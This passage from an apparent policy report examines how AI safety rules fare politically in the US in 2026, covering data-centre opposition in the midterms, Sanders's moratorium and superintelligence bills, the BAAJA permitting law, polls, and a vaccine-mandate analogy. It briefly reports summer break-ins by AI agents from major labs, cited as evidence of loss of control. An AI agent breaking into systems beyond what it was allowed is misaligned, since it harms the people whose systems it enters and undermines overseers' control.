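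A voter can also call more than one issue a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its own exit poll that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Nazzaro and Frazin rank the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres. A Wisconsin poll cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* found strong opposition to data centres, but respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

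The polls agree more closely about data centre construction. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% were opposed, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. The survey's researchers describe it in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

The August survey also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and its makers at 13%, and utility costs at 10%. The last figure is surprisingly low, given that candidates discussed the issue mainly in terms of household bills. Only a minority mentioned AI itself, including one respondent who wanted the technology "proven safe" before companies deployed it widely.

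Democrats won at least 259 House seats and gained six governorships, Lau and colleagues report. Several Democratic candidates had made data centres a central issue. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced a halt to new permits as opposition grew. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said the halt existed "in name only" and wanted a moratorium.

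The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. The issue probably helped Democrats in some races, but the polls cannot show that it changed control of Congress.

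### Two bills from Bernie Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, tied data centres to AI safety in March 2026. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. That law would have to require the government to review and approve AI products before their release, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also have to ensure that workers share in AI's economic gains and that AI does not raise electricity prices or harm communities, according to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

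This bundles the issues together and uses construction as leverage. Companies that wanted to build would have to accept safety rules, and people who only wanted to stop a local project would have a reason to support a safety bill. The subjects are connected in practice, since developers need data centres to train larger models, but the parts of the bill would be hard to separate. If Congress passed only the approval rule, the halt would continue until Congress also dealt with jobs and power prices. A company willing to accept government review would therefore still have a strong reason to fight the bill.

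In September Sanders introduced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention data centres, electricity or jobs. The sponsors' argument was about loss of control, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

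The bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The human-abilities criterion is loose enough that lawyers could argue over whether an existing model already meets it.

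The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The day before the bill's release, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

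Neither bill passed. The September bill had no data-centre provisions, so linkage cannot explain its failure. It had little time before the election, but a Republican Congress and president would have found a halt to advanced AI very hard to accept at any time. The March bill faced the same obstacle, regardless of how its sections on power and jobs affected its support.

Some candidates campaigned on both data centres and AI safety. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, ran mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development, Crowell & Moring reports. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new Democratic senator-elect, was also outspoken on data centres. His AI plan would ban superintelligence and models that design more capable successors, create an independent safety agency, and require companies to report security breaches. Voters who backed either man for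 his stance on data centres also elected a supporter of strict AI safety rules, whether or not they had considered those rules.

### The power-cost law

The law Congress did pass was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote. Supporters advertised its protection for households, but it mainly overhauls federal permitting. In WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, says power lines and data-centre costs make up "about a quarter of the bill". Much of the rest shortens environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against projects, including new data centres.

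*Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the law requires new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who co-wrote the bill, says in WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* that existing data centres must also pay for grid upgrades. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission will write the detailed protections for customers, so it is not yet certain how strong they will be.

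Another author, Democratic senator Martin Heinrich, cited outside estimates that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under the old rules, according to Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs "BAAJA" bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). By the same estimates, the law as a whole would save a household roughly $50 to $78 a year by 2040, much less than the "hundreds of dollars each year" that Senate majority leader John Thune promised.

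The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance BAAJA and passed it on 19 November by 62 to 33. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour and 11 Republicans against, according to Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026). Trump signed it two days later.

| | Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | No new ones until Congress passes a qualifying law | Not mentioned in the summary | Faster permits, with new duties to pay for power |
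| Workers | Must share in AI's gains | Not mentioned in the summary | Construction jobs, but no reported protection from automation |
| AI models | Government approval before release | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause until an agency sets rules | No reported testing duty |
| Outcome by early December 2026 | Not passed | Not passed | Law |

Many critics of BAAJA supported its popular requirement that data centres pay, but objected to its much more divisive provisions for weaker environmental law and less say for Native American tribes. Democrats could present the payments to voters as an achievement. Two leaders of the centrist New Democrat Coalition defended their votes by saying that Congress was imposing "the toughest restrictions on data centers".

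The payments may not have been the main reason the bill passed. Congress had been working on permits for years, and Republicans wanted a law before they lost their majorities. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists thinks the law's broad scope helped, because it makes all kinds of energy projects easier and each side expected its own to benefit. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that unions, oil companies and the clean energy industry all supported it. A pause on AI development would not have given any of these groups new projects to build.

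### Jobs in 33 parliaments

Fear of losing work to AI was also a campaign issue, though it had less effect on legislation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines how politicians discuss AI and work, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026.

The researchers searched for terms about AI and automation and found 19,411 candidate speeches. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology with work. For each of these, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. It was given each speech in its original language, without the speaker's party. It agreed with a human coder on relevance in 97.8% of 538 speeches, and with a second coder in 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen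 for their difficulty.

Four kinds of response appeared in the speeches.

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for companies that adopt AI, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | A say for workers, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Teaching workers new skills |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

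Earlier research on automation had suggested that parties would argue about compensating people who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg expected compensation to matter less while AI's effects on work were still unsettled, and the speeches matched that expectation. Parties mostly disagreed about whether government should speed up AI adoption or control the technology. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and the radical left mostly wanted regulation. Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic parties usually described AI as an opportunity and wanted investment. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but still leaned towards adoption, while greens were divided over how to respond.

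The radical right sided with the mainstream right, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. This suggests that tying a safety rule to jobs would place it in a familiar left–right dispute. Opposition to data centres has broader support, at least among American voters. The comparison is rough because the study covers politicians' statements and the polls cover voters' opinions, and Republican politicians were slower than Republican voters to turn against data centres.

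The study provides little information about rules for frontier models. Its category of regulation covers matters such as workplace monitoring, and a speech about biological weapons would count only if it also dealt with work. Even in 2026, well under 1% of parliamentary speeches were about AI and work. The data also end before the American campaign reached its height, and the latest speeches from Congress still leaned strongly towards opportunity.

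### Should safety advocates join the fight?

Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, sees opposition to data centres as part of a wider unease about AI. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represent both rising energy prices and voters' fear of "being replaced by AI". If he is right, people who object to a data centre might also take an interest in model testing. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres, which gives his view some support.

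AI safety campaigners have few other issues that reach as many people as data centres do. Opposition to data centres has brought in volunteers, local organisations and politicians who want to be seen acting on AI. A campaign group called Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, but the companies lost almost everywhere.

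But allies may want different things, as when unions opposed the Great American AI Act even though it required audits of frontier developers. Testing AI models for biological weapons risks does not help a household worried about its electricity bill, and that household may stop objecting to data centres once they pay for their own power. Politicians can also cite BAAJA as proof that they have acted on AI. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

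BAAJA also weakens the bargain in Sanders's March bill, which would have made companies accept safety rules before they could build. Companies can now build faster in return for paying for power. The negotiations were about permits and energy, and there is no sign that anyone gave up a testing rule to get the law. The risk is that in the next round, legislators who need the industry's consent may find it easier to ask for money than for access to unreleased models.

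The other danger is that testing becomes a partisan issue. Democrats have good electoral reasons to campaign against data centres, and Trump has taken the opposite side. If voters come to see testing as part of the same campaign, Republican legislators will find it harder to support, and Democrats will still need some of their votes in the Senate. The revised FRONTIER Act may already have to proceed without its Republican co-author, though the reason is state laws rather than electricity.

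Testing AI models is not yet a partisan issue. In November two House Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed letting victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has made separate proposals on testing models, data centres' use of energy and water, and retraining workers. A Republican could therefore vote for his testing rule without taking a position on local data centres.

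## What surveys, experiments and bill counts show

The bills described so far attracted unusual attention, so they are a poor guide to how AI rules usually fare. Surveys, experiments and counts of bills cover many more people and proposals, although researchers designed most of them to answer other questions.

### Local officials: similar fears, different remedies

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

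Officials from the two parties expected similar effects from AI. Their expectations did not differ significantly on surveillance, misinformation, jobs or the strength of American democracy, though Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about physical health and quality of life. The officials differed much more by party over policy proposals, which they rated on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The table gives the estimated gaps, adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and type of community. The estimates are for 2022, but the gaps did not change significantly in 2023.

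| Policy | How far Republicans were below Democrats, in points |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
| Higher corporate taxes | 1.3 |
| Wage subsidies | 1.3 |
| Rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 0.8 |
| Bias audits of hiring software | 0.8 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| Retraining for people at risk of losing work | 0.6 |
| Stricter data privacy | No significant difference |

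The gaps are widest on taxes and income support, which the parties fought over long before AI. A sponsor who adds a basic income to a testing bill would therefore probably lose Republicans who could have accepted the tests. The earlier survey of 129 state legislators' offices also found more agreement on the need for regulation than on its form.

One question covered rules to make systems "safe, robust, and fair", so an official who wanted tests for dangerous failures but disliked rules on bias had to give a single answer to both. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. Local officials may also hold different views from the state and federal legislators who vote on bills about frontier models.

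### Party gaps in the 2026 polls

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, asked Americans in mid-2026 about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it, a modest gap of 12 points.

A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in September found even broader support for a similar idea. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reports that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. The poll did not establish whether respondents would choose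 safety or staying ahead of China if the two conflicted.

Party differences are larger on some subjects that politicians connect with AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers 1,000 likely Georgia voters interviewed in October. Among them, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported more government regulation of AI, a gap of 21 points, while 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed new data centres, a gap of 32 points. Because the same people answered both questions, this is fairly good evidence that data centres divided Georgians more than regulation did, though it comes from one state during a campaign.

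A national poll of 2,140 adults in September found a similar contrast. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A testing rule would thus start with more agreement if it were presented as a way to keep AI under human control than as part of environmental policy.

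Neither party has yet convinced most voters that it would handle AI better. In Labow's report, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. But opinions divide sharply when a question names politicians. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* describes a survey in which Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have done better on AI regulation than Donald Trump, her opponent in 2024. ScienceBlog stresses that this was the smallest gap of any policy area in the survey (the gap on immigration was 75 points), but it is still several times larger than the gap on reviewing models before release. The questions measure different things, since people can agree on a rule and disagree about who should run it. Still, a familiar name could plausibly split support for a rule that both parties'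 voters like.

Attitudes to AI also seem to change with the party in power. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures opinion daily, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats from December 2024, the month after Trump's election. The paper suggests that people trust a powerful new technology more when their own party is in charge. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others, such as technology executives' support for Trump.

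Some apparent party differences reflect education rather than ideology. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but that education accounted for the gap. Fear of losing a job to AI was an exception. The parties were indistinguishable on it through 2025, but a 4.2-point gap then appeared that education and occupation could not explain.

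Most poll questions don't mention drawbacks, and many people will approve of safety if it appears to have none. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland tries to avoid this problem by giving people background information and arguments for and against each policy before they answer. Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* says majorities in both parties still supported regulation.

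Voter agreement is a weak predictor of legislation. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) surveyed more than 40,000 people on 14 topics, including AI, and found 106 policies that majorities of both parties supported nationally. Nearly all the questions came from bills or executive proposals. Politicians evidently have many popular proposals to choose from, so popularity alone will not get a testing rule enacted.

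### A choice between two invented rules

A poll can show that people like a rule without showing which part of it they like. To find out, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States each judged nine pairs of proposals.

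| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rule | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, distrust technology firms or dislike international rules, and the researchers cannot tell which from a single choice. But across the experiment, safety appeared equally often with governments and with firms, and equally often at each level. So the other features cancel out when the researchers compare all the proposals aimed at safety with those aimed at innovation.

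Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time, and those aimed at innovation about 44%. Government authorship and international rules each added only about three points. In the sample pair, Proposal 1 has government authorship and Proposal 2 is international, so those effects roughly cancel, and Proposal 1 is ahead because it aims at safety rather than innovation. Against randomly chosen rivals, Proposal 1 would win about 56% of the time and Proposal 2 about 44%.

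The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. Left–right ideology made no clear difference to which designs people preferred. This does not necessarily contradict the party gaps in American polls, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not compare Democrats with Republicans. They measured ideology through questions about equality, ownership and the role of government, and combined answers from seven countries.

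About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them left the results much the same. A greater limitation for studying linkage is that the invented rules had no sponsors, opponents or amendments. The experiment therefore measures what people want from a rule before politicians have told them which side supports it.

### Changing the frame or naming a party

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came closer to testing linkage. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, they showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. An argument about another subject can therefore change opinions about AI policy. But the messages changed what people believed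 about AI itself, and the experiment did not test whether people would reject a specific safety rule because of an environmental dispute.

The aim of a rule matters too. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans why developers should adjust what their systems produce. People in both countries supported accuracy and safety more strongly than reducing bias or promoting a vision of a better society. The survey was about chatbots' output, so it cannot show that changing a law's stated aim would win votes. But the result fits what happened in Idaho, where the sponsor gained support after dropping his bias test.

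Research on other technologies suggests that politicisation alone can reduce support for a technology. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Bolsen and Druckman (2015) gave people information about fracking or carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes used in advanced materials. Scientific information could increase support, while politicised information could reduce it. Warning people about politicisation, correcting it or encouraging them to be accurate helped to restore support. If the same applies to AI, a bill's sponsor might do better to warn legislators early that opponents will change the subject than to rebut each claim later. However, the experiment measured support for technologies, and support for restricting them could respond differently.

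Several researchers have named parties or well-known people in studies of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which some Americans learned about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. Learning about the deception increased support for restricting AI but did not significantly reduce the favourability of the party responsible. Even in one group of 1,477 people who strongly preferred the Republicans, about 41% wanted an immediate halt to powerful AI. The experiment named parties only as misusers of AI, so it does not show how people respond when a party proposes a rule.

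The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* removed the names from prominent people's statements about AI before asking voters to judge them, which isolates the message from the speaker. Showing a second, randomly chosen group the same statements with the names included would measure how much the speaker matters.

The campaign group Demand Progress (2025) did name a sponsor. It told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states regulating AI, and 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. That figure cannot show how much the names mattered, because many Democrats would have disliked the bill anyway. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would describe the same testing rule to several randomly chosen groups. It would attribute the rule to different parties for different groups, name no sponsor to one group,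 and tell another that the rule would affect electricity prices.

The closest evidence comes from research on other issues. Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that once politicians divide along party lines, people tend to follow their own party and give less weight to how strong the arguments are. A sponsor therefore has the best chance of persuading people on the merits before the parties take sides.

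### Counting bills

Most AI bills fail whether or not anyone fights over them. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, and enacted 14, or about 7%, according to figures cited by Hatz and colleagues. The trade group CCIA's count for 2025 gives a rate of about 12%. The two counts may use different definitions of an AI bill, so they do not show that bills became more likely to pass.

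The effect of a controversy is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a legislature considers 100 AI bills, and 20 become tied to another dispute. If 18 of those 20 fail and 72 of the other 80 also fail, the failure rate is 90% in both groups, and linkage has made no difference. Someone who looked only at the 20 linked bills might still conclude that the disputes defeated them.

*Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) examined which states adopted AI laws and how individual legislators voted. Economic conditions, including unemployment and inflation, helped predict adoption. Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to support bills with consumer protections, in an early period when many AI bills still passed with support from both sides.

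Those differences do not amount to linkage. A Republican who votes against a consumer protection bill may simply oppose the business regulation it would add, and roll-call votes don't record legislators' reasons. Jacobson and colleagues examined the arguments, but only for five laws that passed. Parinandi and colleagues covered far more legislation but did not measure whether debate had moved to subjects outside the text.

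None of the bill studies described here measures linkage. To do so, researchers would need a sample that includes failed bills. They could list the subjects in each bill, then measure how much of the testimony and debate concerned other subjects and when those subjects first appeared. The timing matters because opponents may raise a new subject only after a bill is in trouble. The study of speeches in 33 parliaments shows that a language model can sort political debate on this scale. Bills that attract little attention would still be hard to study because many never get a hearing.

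### Bundled bills in Congress

The evidence on bundling is better because a bill's text shows what legislators have put together. In *Hitching a Ride* (2001), the political scientist Glen Krutz found that omnibus bills, large packages of many measures from different policy areas, were much more likely to become law than ordinary bills. His *Getting around Gridlock* (2000) linked greater use of such packages to a larger number of important laws.

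In Krutz's account, party leaders start with core provisions that most members want or that Congress must pass, then attach measures that might fail on their own. Members who dislike one attachment have to weigh it against everything else in the bill, and the president must sign or veto the whole package. Few people have time to examine every section, so a minor measure that would have been contested as a separate bill may go unchallenged.

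This seems to contradict Finocchiaro and Jenkins's research on killer amendments, which found a handful of bills that failed because of an added subject. The outcome depends mainly on who adds the subject and why. Leaders who want a package to pass choose additions its supporters will tolerate, while opponents look for ones that will divide them. Leaders can still misjudge what supporters will tolerate, as Republicans did when they put a moratorium on state AI laws in their budget bill.

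Krutz's findings do not mean that joining a package would raise a testing rule's chance of passing to the omnibus success rate. Leaders tend to attach measures that they already favour and expect to survive, so some of these would have passed anyway. His main evidence also comes from 1979 to 1994, when the parties in Congress were less divided than they are now. Greater division may make packages more necessary, since fewer separate bills can pass, but it also gives each party more reason to reject the other's additions.

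### Two vaccines, one fight

Two similar proposals for school vaccine requirements in the United States met different reactions. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex and cause cancer, and vaccines prevent both. Federal advisers recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, and most states came to require it for school or childcare without much argument about sex. The first HPV vaccine, Merck's Gardasil, won approval in June 2006 for girls and young women. Proposals to require it for school soon led to a dispute over whether the state was encouraging teenage sex and overriding parents. Texas governor Rick Perry ordered a requirement in February 2007, and the legislature overturned it within months.

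In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), Yale law professor Dan Kahan argues that Merck made conflict over the HPV vaccine likely by seeking fast approval for a vaccine for girls and campaigning for mandates in state legislatures. Parents first heard about the vaccine through political news, with familiar partisans on each side. Most had learned about the hepatitis B vaccine from their children's doctors, and health officials had usually decided whether to require it. Kahan thinks the HPV vaccine could have become just as routine if Merck had waited for approval for both sexes and left mandates to the usual public health bodies.

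*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) supports part of this explanation. In an experiment, the researchers gave about 1,500 Americans balanced arguments for and against requiring the vaccine. People with different cultural values disagreed more after reading them. The researchers then attributed the arguments to invented experts whose appearance and publications suggested particular values. Disagreement grew when each expert took the side that people with those values would expect, and shrank when the experts swapped sides. In AI policy, a similar swap would be a conservative security official arguing for a testing rule and a progressive campaigner arguing against it.

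The experiment shows that messengers can affect disagreement about a mandate, but not that a different launch would have prevented the fight. The vaccines differed in other ways. Gardasil was new and expensive, and states would have required it for girls of about 11 or 12 rather than babies. In 2004 Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx over heart risks, and Perry's former chief of staff was lobbying for the company. A legislator could object to the price, the lack of long-term data or the lobbying without having any view on sexual morality.

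British schools began offering the HPV vaccine to girls in 2008 and did not include boys until 2019, but the programme met much less resistance than in the United States. Offering the vaccine only to girls was therefore not enough to cause an American-style fight. However, British parents could refuse the vaccine, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from delivering it through the health service and how much from making it voluntary.

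Setting hepatitis B vaccine policy administratively kept it out of party politics for decades, but that did not last here either once political leaders chose to challenge the policy. In September 2025 Trump said newborns did not need the vaccine because the disease is sexually transmitted, and that December the federal advisory committee stopped recommending a dose at birth for every baby.

Some people also object to Kahan's remedy on democratic grounds. Legislatures give parents a public place to contest a requirement that affects their children, while health boards attract far less attention. Moving a decision to experts may prevent a misleading argument about sex, but it can give people fewer chances to challenge the mandate itself.
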